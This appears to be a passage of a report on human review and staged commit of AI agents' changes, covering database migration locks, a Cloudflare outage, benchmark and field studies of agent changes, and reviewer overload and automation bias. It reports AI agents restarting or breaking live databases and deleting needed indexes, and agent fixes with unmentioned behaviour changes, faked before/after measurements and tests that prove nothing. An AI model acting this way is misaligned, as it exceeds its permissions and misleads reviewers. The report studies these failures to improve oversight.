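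An agent can handle part of an incident live and stage the rest. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out that engineers usually restore service first and look for the root cause later. If a new version of the invoice code is failing, an agent could switch the live service back to the previous version within a bounded transaction. It could then find the bug on a copy and submit the permanent repair as an ordinary change set, since the repair can wait for a reviewer once service is restored.

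## Can a reviewer tell from a change set what will happen when it runs?

A change set lists the lines, settings and rows that will be different after the commit, but a reviewer often can't tell from it what the change will do. That also depends on how much data production holds, how busy it is, what else is running at the time, and which other systems use the result. Terraform marks values that can't be determined before apply. Most diffs have no such marks, so a reviewer may not notice that anything is missing.

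### A one-line migration that blocks every invoice

Suppose the billing agent finds a few invoices without a tax code. It fills them in and adds one line to the migration, so that the database will refuse such invoices in future:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ALTER COLUMN tax_code SET NOT NULL;
```

The agent tests this on a copy with 1,000 invoices, where it takes a few milliseconds and works correctly. Production has 200 million invoices, and customers look them up all day.

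According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an ALTER TABLE command takes an "access exclusive" lock unless the documentation notes an exception. While a command holds that lock, no other query can even read the table. Neon explains that, for this particular command, the database keeps the lock while it scans every row for missing values. On a busy morning, that could go as follows:

- **10:00:00** An accountant starts a five-minute report that reads the invoices table.
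- **10:01:00** The migration starts. It needs the table to itself, so it waits for the report to finish.
- **10:01:01** A customer opens an invoice. This read could run alongside the report, but it has to queue behind the migration.
- **10:05:00** The report ends. The migration gets its lock and scans the table for 40 seconds.
- **10:05:40** The migration releases the lock, and the waiting reads can run.

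If the table normally gets 50 requests a second, the delay affects about 14,000 of them:

```
blocked time     = wait for earlier queries + time holding the lock
                 = 240 s + 40 s = 280 s

delayed requests ≈ 50 per second × 280 s = 14,000
```

The diff shows neither the 40-second scan nor the four-minute wait that make up the blocked time. Testing on a full-size copy would reveal the scan, but it would reveal the wait only if someone also ran a long report on the copy.

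Sinjakli (2015) described this kind of queue in a talk about a 15-second outage during a database change at GoCardless, a payments company. In the talk's example, a slow query delays a command that adds one column, and that command then blocks a simple lookup of a single payment. Adding an empty column takes almost no time, so nearly all of the delay comes from the queue.

A safer migration is longer and looks more complicated:

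```
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE invoices
  ADD CONSTRAINT tax_code_present NOT NULL tax_code NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE invoices VALIDATE CONSTRAINT tax_code_present;
```

The second command applies the rule to new invoices without scanning the old ones. The third checks the old ones without the exclusive lock. PostgreSQL gained this option for NOT NULL rules in version 18, as *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* (2025) explains. The second command still needs a brief exclusive lock and could queue behind the accountant's report, so the first line makes the database cancel the command after two seconds of waiting. The agent can try again later. With that limit, the reviewer doesn't need to know whether anyone will be running a report.

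### No checker can be right about every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The same reasoning shows that no tool can determine, for every script, whether running it would delete the invoices table.

1. Suppose a checker exists that always answers this question correctly.
2. Someone writes a script that gives its own text to the checker.
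3. If the checker answers "yes", the script stops without deleting anything. If it answers "no", the script deletes the table.

The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of how a program's output depends on its input that some programs have and others lack.

Turing's result rules out a checker that is right about every script, but a checker could still be right about most scripts and return "don't know" for the rest. For example, a simple rule could flag every SET NOT NULL command on a table with more than a million rows. Missing information is also much more likely to hold reviewers back than Turing's result is. No analysis of the migration can reveal that an accountant will start a report at 10:00, because that fact isn't in the migration.

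Testing a specific property is therefore more useful than trying to predict everything. For the billing job, a team could test that:

- every corrected total equals the sum of the invoice's lines plus tax;
- the old and new code agree on every invoice that was already correct;
- no command holds an exclusive lock for more than two seconds under a realistic load.

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test covers only the data and conditions it used. For the first two properties, the agent can test every invoice on the database branch. The third property also depends on the load, which a test can only imitate. The lock timeout does not enforce this property in production, because it limits how long a command waits for a lock, not how long it holds the lock.

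### How a permission change took down Cloudflare

Cloudflare operates a network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites got error pages for about three hours, in the company's worst outage since 2019. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a database so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables. The users already had access to the tables themselves, and the change was meant to make that access explicit.
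2. Another program regularly asked the database for the columns of a particular table, but its query did not specify which database to look in. It had always received one set of columns. Now it also received duplicates from the underlying tables.
3. The program used those columns to build a "feature file" for the system that detects bots. The duplicates pushed the file above 200 features, compared with about 60 normally.
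4. Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network, as it did every few minutes.
5. The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. Its code did not handle the resulting error, so it crashed.

| What someone could have read before the release | What happened at runtime |
|---|---|
| The permission change makes existing access explicit | Users see columns from a second database |
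| The query does not name a database | The number of rows more than doubles |
| The routing software accepts at most 200 features | The file exceeds the limit and the software crashes |
| Each new file goes to the whole network | Sites around the world fail within minutes |

All the facts in the left column existed before 11:05, but in different systems. A diff of the permission change would have shown only the first of them. To predict the outage, a reviewer would have had to know that the query existed, notice the missing database name, and connect it to a memory limit in software that had nothing to do with permissions.

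The runtime behaviour was also confusing because Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, and the query returned duplicates only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, and the team at first suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

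An older version of the routing software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots would have turned away many real people. Customers on that version saw no error pages.

Cloudflare planned to check its own generated files as strictly as it checks files from users, and to add more switches to turn a feature off everywhere. The file check would help even if nobody could predict the duplicates. If the routing software had rejected an oversized file and kept using the previous one, the permission change would probably have caused an internal alert instead of an outage.

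### Rehearsal, shadow traffic and gradual release

Teams can learn more about a change by running it. The shadow deployments and gradual releases that Krentsel and colleagues recommend do this with limited risk, and so does a rehearsal on a clone:

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal on a clone | The exact change runs on a realistic copy while software records errors, delays and locks | Anything the copy lacks, such as other users or connected systems |
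| Shadow traffic | A new version receives copies of live requests, and the system discards its answers | How people react, and the effects of any action that the shadow system blocks |
| Gradual release | A small share of real users gets the change first, then more | Rare faults in the first group, and effects that spread beyond it |

A rehearsal can reveal only the problems that occur under the conditions it reproduces. For the tax code migration, it needs a clone about the same size as production, a steady flow of ordinary requests, and at least one long report. If production has a standby server, which keeps a second copy of the data ready, the clone needs one too. At Cloudflare, rehearsing the permission change on a copy of the database alone would have found nothing wrong. To reveal the problem, the rehearsal would also have had to build a feature file and load it into the routing software.

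Shadow traffic is useful for code that answers requests. The corrected invoice code could receive a copy of every live request for a day, while software compared its totals with those of the old code. This tests the new code on unusual invoices that nobody thought to include in the test cases. But the shadow version needs its own database branch and effect outbox, or it could charge a customer's card a second time. Copied requests can also provide realistic load for a rehearsal.

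Rehearsal and shadow traffic can run before approval, so the change set can include their results. But a gradual release starts the commit, and any fault affects real users. The reviewer therefore has to approve a plan that specifies the size of each stage, the measurements that would stop the release, and how to reverse it.

The choice of measurements matters. A release that watches only for error pages would have missed the false bot scores on Cloudflare's older software.

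Cloudflare was releasing the permission change gradually, but that did not contain the damage, because even one updated part of the database could produce a file that went to the whole network. A gradual release has to cover what the change produces as well as the change itself. Cloudflare had a good reason to distribute the file quickly, since attackers change tactics quickly. Testing each file on a few machines for a minute first would have slowed distribution somewhat, but it would probably have caught this crash, because it happened immediately.

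Some changes can't be released to 1% of users. For example, a migration that locks a table locks it for everyone who uses it. Splitting the migration into separate commands gives a benefit similar to a gradual release, because each command can fail without blocking the table for long.

### PGAIBench: 13 harmful changes to live databases

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (23 November 2026) tested whether leading AI models can safely change a PostgreSQL database while it is in use. Each test cluster had a primary server, which accepts changes, and a second server that keeps a copy of the primary's data. Simulated users kept the cluster busy while the model worked.

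The tasks focus on commands that are valid but dangerous under particular conditions. For example, deleting a table takes milliseconds on a test copy with 128 rows, but deleting a 5.1-terabyte table can hold up the second server, which applies updates from the primary. Another change works when nobody is connected but slows down badly with thousands of idle connections. Some settings must be raised on the second server before the primary, or the second server stops applying updates.

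Models acting alone harmed the live clusters 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, yet in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database. Three attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal only because the model's own check after the change exceeded its threshold.

In another case, Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up database searches. The indexes looked unused because PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server, and the primary wasn't using them. Queries on the other server did use them, and became very slow without them. A reviewer who saw the deletion and the primary's statistics would have had good reason to approve it.

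PostgresAI proposes dividing the work into three roles:

- The **Analyst**, an AI model, investigates the problem and drafts the change. It can't write to production.
- The **Auditor**, a separate AI model, reviews the draft and the measurements from a rehearsal. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back.
- The **Actor**, ordinary software, rehearses each step on a two-server clone and applies only the approved steps. It is the only part that can write to production.

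The company then replayed the models' earlier changes through this arrangement. Together, the rehearsal and the Auditor blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 changes that were safe or unclassified. The rehearsal stopped failed queries, long lock waits and stalled copying between servers without using an AI model.

Blocking 12 of 13 harms is promising, but with so few cases, the true share blocked could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent. The uncertainty is probably greater, because repeated attempts at one task can fail for the same reason. The test also reused the original study's cases instead of trying new ones. And because it replayed finished changes, the models had no chance to respond to a rejection. In live use, a model could correct its mistake or keep submitting variations until one passed.

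Another reason for caution is that PostgresAI sells database cloning tools and advertises rehearsing changes on copies, so the result supports its own product. In that product, the database's owner gives final approval, but the Auditor in the benchmark is an AI, so the 12 blocked changes don't show that a human reviewer would have made the same decisions.

The Auditor's performance also depended on the model. GLM-5.3 approved a dangerous SET NOT NULL command after a fast, successful rehearsal on a small table, the same mistake as in the tax code example. Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything. For most models, though, real measurements from the clone cleared up false alarms.

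A human reviewer could easily make GLM's mistake if the change set showed only a green tick and "migration passed in 4 ms". It should also show the number of rows in the clone and in production, the load during the rehearsal, the longest lock wait, and which servers the software monitored.

### Do agents measure their performance fixes?

Reading a diff can't establish how fast code runs, so performance fixes are a good test of whether reviewers get evidence about behaviour. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents submitted to 582 public code repositories up to October 2025. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes that were no longer open.

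Only 15% of the merged fixes came with a measurement, such as a timing or a memory figure, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. Of all the fixes, 11% included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected cases. Maintainers were more likely to merge a fix if their repository had often accepted agents' work before. There was no sign that tests or measurements improved a fix's chances.

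Qi and colleagues tested whether merged fixes worked by running 30 of them against the code they replaced. They ran each version 12 times on each of three input sizes. A fix counted as working if it was at least 5% faster on the largest input, by a statistically clear margin, and achieved any specific improvement the agent had promised.

| Result | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Met the standard | 18 |
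| Faster, but by less than promised | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower | 9 |

The effect of a change often depended on the input size. One fix replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range. The binary search was 9% slower on the four keys in the agent's own test and 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys. It also failed to find a key if the keys had been added in descending order, which the agent's tests would not have revealed.

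The researchers generated extra tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new code. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a functional change that the agent's description did not mention. One new rate limiter, meant to stop clients from sending too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another fix crashed when a program registered its 32nd type of component. As with Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, these faults appear only when a count gets high enough, so a small test passes.

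Property tests can find errors without anyone having to predict every effect of the new code. Here, checking only that the old and new versions gave the same answer was enough to find errors that had survived review.

The researchers chose the 30 fixes because they could build and run them in isolation. This favours small changes with small gains, so performance fixes in general may fail less often. The agents were also older than the models in PGAIBench.

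A reported measurement doesn't guarantee that a fix will deliver the claimed improvement either. In a separate test of rejected fixes that included measurements, the claimed improvement held up in 6 of 23. One agent had used the same version of the code for both its "before" and "after" figures. These tests were less thorough, with only three runs per version, and the researchers' own AI agent had to devise the workload for 16 of the fixes. Some claims may therefore have been true under conditions the tests did not reproduce.

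Even a passing performance test can provide almost no evidence that a fix works. One agent added a test that required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old code already took about 41 microseconds, more than 2,000 times less. The agent's tests could run on the old code in 28 merged fixes, and in 17 of those they passed without the fix. Qi and colleagues recommend that a performance test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. A staging system could run both versions automatically on a realistic amount of data and show the two results next to the diff.

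## Do people review large change sets carefully?

Better evidence next to the diff helps only if someone has time to read it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a reviewer can spend 90 minutes a day on other people's changes, and that a careful look at each one takes 15 minutes. The reviewer can handle six a day. Then the team starts using agents, and twelve arrive every day:

```
daily capacity                 = 90 min ÷ 15 min = 6 changes
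queue after 10 working days    = (12 − 6) × 10   = 60 changes
time for each, with no queue   = 90 min ÷ 12     = 7.5 min
```

Either the queue grows by six changes a day or reviewers spend half as long on each change. With deferred commit, a queue also creates more work, because change sets that go out of date while they wait need another review.

The number of change sets doesn't show how much a reviewer has to check. The billing job counts as one, but it contains a code edit, a migration, 40 credits and 40 emails. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on it has about 11 seconds per item. Similar items take less time, so the reviewer might read three emails closely and skim the amounts in the rest. That is sensible if software filled in all 40 from one template. If the agent wrote each email separately, a mistake could be in one the reviewer only skimmed.

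### Habituation and automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may look less closely after many uneventful approvals. Groves and Thompson defined habituation in 1970 as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". *When information security depends on font size* applies this definition to security warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on warnings, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

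*Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* describes habituation as a form of learning that leads people to ignore content, so even a well-rested reviewer can be habituated. Habituation can also spread to an unfamiliar warning that looks like earlier ones. Change sets from the same agent share a layout, so one that deletes a table may look much like the fifty harmless ones before it. Habituation is probably slower in code review than with repeated warnings, though, because every change set contains something new.

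Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition, which Mosier and colleagues gave in 1996. They distinguished errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the billing job, approving a needless credit because the agent proposed it would be an error of commission, and overlooking a wrong tax rate because all the tests passed would be an error of omission.

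*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows how strong the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
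|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary work. Still, a reviewer who reads an agent's confident summary before its diff is in a similar position. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

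Some programmers report something similar with code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' public comments, includes one about senior developers approving code that "looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". But other commenters became more suspicious after seeing an AI tool give different answers on different runs. These are opinions, so they suggest a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

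Accountability seems to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment, also by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This is one more reason to record by name who gave each approval.

### A company that doubled its output

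The best evidence on capacity comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month. The company reached this target after ten months. By then it had labelled about 90% of its new pull requests as AI-authored.

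Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the company also had more developers. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The changes also got longer, with the median pull request growing from 35 lines to 61. Human review thinned out over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
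| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A silent approval, with no written comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a review "substantive" if it has a human-written comment. The median reviewer wrote about three substantive reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a silent approval stayed flat only because the total number of pull requests was growing quickly.

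Percentages can give the impression that people were doing less. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests otherwise. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the company later had 310:

| Type of human review | Out of 100 earlier | Out of 310 later |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | about 145 |
| None | 11 | about 100 |

People were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person had visibly reviewed grew about ninefold.

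In the opening example, the reviewer had to choose between a growing queue and rushed reviews. This company instead let many changes skip human review. He et al. measured the time from a pull request's first saved change to its merge. The 90th percentile peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell as more changes skipped human review. For pull requests that received a commented review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, longer than the roughly 63 hours before the growth.

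An engineer who approves a change without commenting may still have reviewed it carefully. They may have read 60 lines closely and found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may have already caught the small mistakes they would have pointed out. He et al. counted comments but could not observe how much anyone read. The records may also overstate human review if agents submitted some approvals through people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI.

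Reviewers did not seem to review AI-authored pull requests less carefully than others. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those the company labelled AI-authored were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The two groups may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is more consistent with reviewers having too much to read than with them trusting AI too much.

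### What reviewers say about the load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then received 2,590 survey responses from its wider workforce. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, so the 90 minutes a day in the opening example is realistic.

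The survey asked how often reviewers ran into various problems, and whether each had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI:

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
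| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The third row matters most here because He and colleagues could not tell from their records whether a silent approval followed a careful reading. In that row, about a third of reviewers said that at least half the time they had not looked as thoroughly as they wanted to. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

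Descriptions of changes have improved, presumably because AI writes them easily. But a good description can accompany a change that its author doesn't understand, and then the reviewer has to work out the reasons alone. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Respondents were willing to spend time on AI-authored changes that had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

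When any of these is missing, the reviewer has to do work the author skipped, and a 15-minute review may take 30 minutes. An agent's change set could easily lack all of them. The billing agent can produce an explanation on request, but the company may never have decided, for example, that the migration should discard the old values.

The review load also tires people. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents agreed that review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. Respondents who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less trouble keeping up.

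Only about 9% of the people Newman and colleagues invited responded, and those who were struggling may have been more willing to answer. The comparisons with earlier years rely on memory. The survey and interview results also conflicted in places. Interviewees complained that authors were ignoring their feedback more often, but survey respondents reported that this had become less common. The interviewees reviewed far more than most of their colleagues, so the problems may be concentrated among the busiest reviewers. If so, a company that looks only at its average review load could miss these problems.

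### Who reviews agents' pull requests in public projects?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, AI tools alone had reviewed 23%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

It is fairer to compare agents and people within projects that had pull requests from both. In those projects, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Human involvement therefore seems to depend much more on the project than on who wrote the code.

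On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who writes such an instruction is involved in the work, but may not have judged whether the change is right.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell whether someone had read it silently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, so the 61% does not measure how much code went unread.

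In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation by comparing the earlier and later reviews of 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Line-by-line comments fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

Several checks support habituation as the explanation. The pull requests did not get smaller. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The rise in approvals was also more closely related to each person's own experience than to the date.

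But the agents were improving during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. If the code got better, approving more of it was the right response. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on, however closely they read. Yu and colleagues disagree, arguing that reviewers who had merely gained confidence would still inspect the code as closely. Reviews also arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which could reflect a backlog but is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

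This study and the one by Duma and colleagues draw on the same collection of pull requests, so their findings are not fully independent. By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have examined the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more correction.

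Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments per line will fall whenever code grows faster than the number of reviewers, even if each reviewer works as hard as ever, so this result is better evidence of limited reviewer capacity than of habituation.

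### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Most research on review concerns code, but a change set like the billing job's also contains credits and emails. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they check the code agents write and the actions agents ask to take. The survey listed seven types of action, including reading files that contain secrets, changing production settings and running destructive commands.

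Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of these types of action without close review. So did 65 of the other 97 (67%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully are apparently not much more careful when they approve actions.

The 61% would include even a developer who checks everything except web access. For individual types of action, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and other outside services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a habit, not a mistake.

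Developers who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This suggests that a training session on past incidents is unlikely to be enough to ensure careful review, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

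Many of these developers were paying attention in another way. More than half (57%) watched their agents' output and stepped in when necessary, for these reasons:

| Reason for stepping in | Developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
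| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

They stepped in mostly to get the right result and less often to prevent damage. Perhaps dangerous commands are rarer than misunderstandings. People may also notice misunderstandings more easily, because they know what they asked for but may not know what a command will do.

In one encouraging result for deferred commit, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Staging does the same for emails and database rows. However, cautious people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely. Half of all respondents also agreed that, because rewriting would take too long, they sometimes approved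 agent-written code they did not fully understand, even though a diff was available.

Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They received 583 submissions and discarded 380, including 251 completed suspiciously fast. The respondents do not represent developers in general, although the main results were similar in both recruitment groups.

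The answers also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. If respondents wanted to look conscientious, the true rate of quick approvals is higher than reported. The questions did not cover lists of pre-approved actions, and a developer who uses one may see only the riskier requests. The questions were also about requests that interrupt a run. Someone reviewing a finished batch might be more careful, or might be less careful because there are so many items to review at once.

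### Does thinner review let more mistakes through?

Fewer comments are a problem only if more mistakes reach real systems. He et al. looked for signs of this and mostly did not find them. Reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of the study. Individual developers' share of reverts did not rise when they started using AI.

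The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-authored changes soon afterwards. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs.

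He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say that they cannot rule out other costs. They have several reasons for caution:

- The share of reverts can fall simply because the total number of pull requests rises. Reverts per developer did increase, to about 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.
- Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times the earlier level. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.
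- The data did not cover outages, undiscovered faults or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.
- The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may have a different experience.

Reverts also depend on someone noticing the problem, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer problems. Automated review expanded greatly while human review shrank, so the flat revert rate reflects both changes and does not show what would have happened if only human review had changed.

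Alternatively, human review may never have caught many of these mistakes, in which case losing some of it would do little harm. Qi and colleagues found unmentioned changes in merged performance fixes, which gives this some support. But they did not compare light reviews with thorough ones, so their result shows that mistakes get past reviewers, but not whether more careful reading would have caught them.

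The revert rate is also a weak measure for deferred commit because it counts only mistakes that someone can undo in code. It would not count a wrong apology sent to 40 customers. A company might reasonably accept quick approvals for code that it can easily restore, but the evidence from He and colleagues doesn't support doing the same for emails and payments.

To measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. In the mammogram experiment, they knew because they had chosen which suggestions would be wrong. In the pull request studies, they didn't know, and none of those studies tested whether reviewers understood what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly at AI laboratories by having the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without AI's help. Development of that work would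 stop if they couldn't explain it, and resume only once they could.

A smaller company could run a version of the mammogram experiment on its own reviewers. It could prepare practice change sets, swap two customers' amounts in some of them, and compare how often reviewers notice the swap when they have six sets to read in a day and when they have twelve.

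## Can better presentation or automated review make approval meaningful?

A reviewer with 15 minutes for the billing job can't read all 82 items closely. The company can arrange the change set so that the reviewer spends those minutes on the items that matter most, or it can have software do some of the reading. Some evidence supports each approach, but nearly all of it comes from code or laboratory tasks, and none comes from a mixed batch of code, credits and emails.

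### Smaller change sets and better ordering

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested the usual advice to split large changes. Of 28 developers and students, half reviewed one pull request that mixed a tidy-up of existing code with a new feature, and half reviewed the same work as two pull requests. Splitting led to fewer false alarms, but reviewers found no more defects and understood the purpose of the changes no better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

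*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each extra file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. Files were least likely to need a later bug fix in pull requests of around ten files, rather than in the smallest ones, perhaps because very small changes leave out context reviewers need. These findings are correlations. Files that received comments were also no less likely to need a fix later.

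Splitting the billing migration from the code that depends on it would remove that sort of context. It makes more sense to split the job by who can judge each part, so that a programmer gets the code and migration together and someone in accounts gets the credits and emails.

The order of the items matters too. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a five-file change with two planted bugs, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at exactly level 2. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, position made no difference.

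This is fairly good support for showing deletions and outward messages first, but it is still an inference because the experiment did not test sorting by risk. Items moved down the list may also get less attention.

Grouping items by their consequences is only advice so far. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) proposes a "merge-readiness pack", in which the agent sorts its evidence under headings such as how it tested the change and why it chose the approach. For the billing job, a pack ordered by how hard each item is to undo might look like this:

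| Order | Item | What software checks | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 emails | Every address belongs to the invoiced customer, and every amount matches a credit | Does the wording promise anything the company doesn't intend? |
| 2 | Migration | No row disappears, and the pack lists every column whose old values will | Does anyone still need those values? |
| 3 | 40 credits | Every credit equals the overpayment, and nobody has refunded it already | Do the largest and strangest amounts make sense? |
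| 4 | Invoice code | Old and new code agree on every invoice that was already right | Is this the tax rule the company should apply? |

The third column contains invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the agent changes. Software can check all 40 emails in the time a person takes to open one. Such checks stopped the invalid changes in the Atomix tests, but they catch only the mistakes that someone thought of. Someone other than the agent that made the change should write the invariants, because an agent that misread the tax rule will probably repeat the error in its invariant.

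### Making the reviewer answer a question

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared such steps with ordinary explanations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The forcing functions reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people tended to perform better with the designs they liked less.

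*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people review an agent's proposal. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

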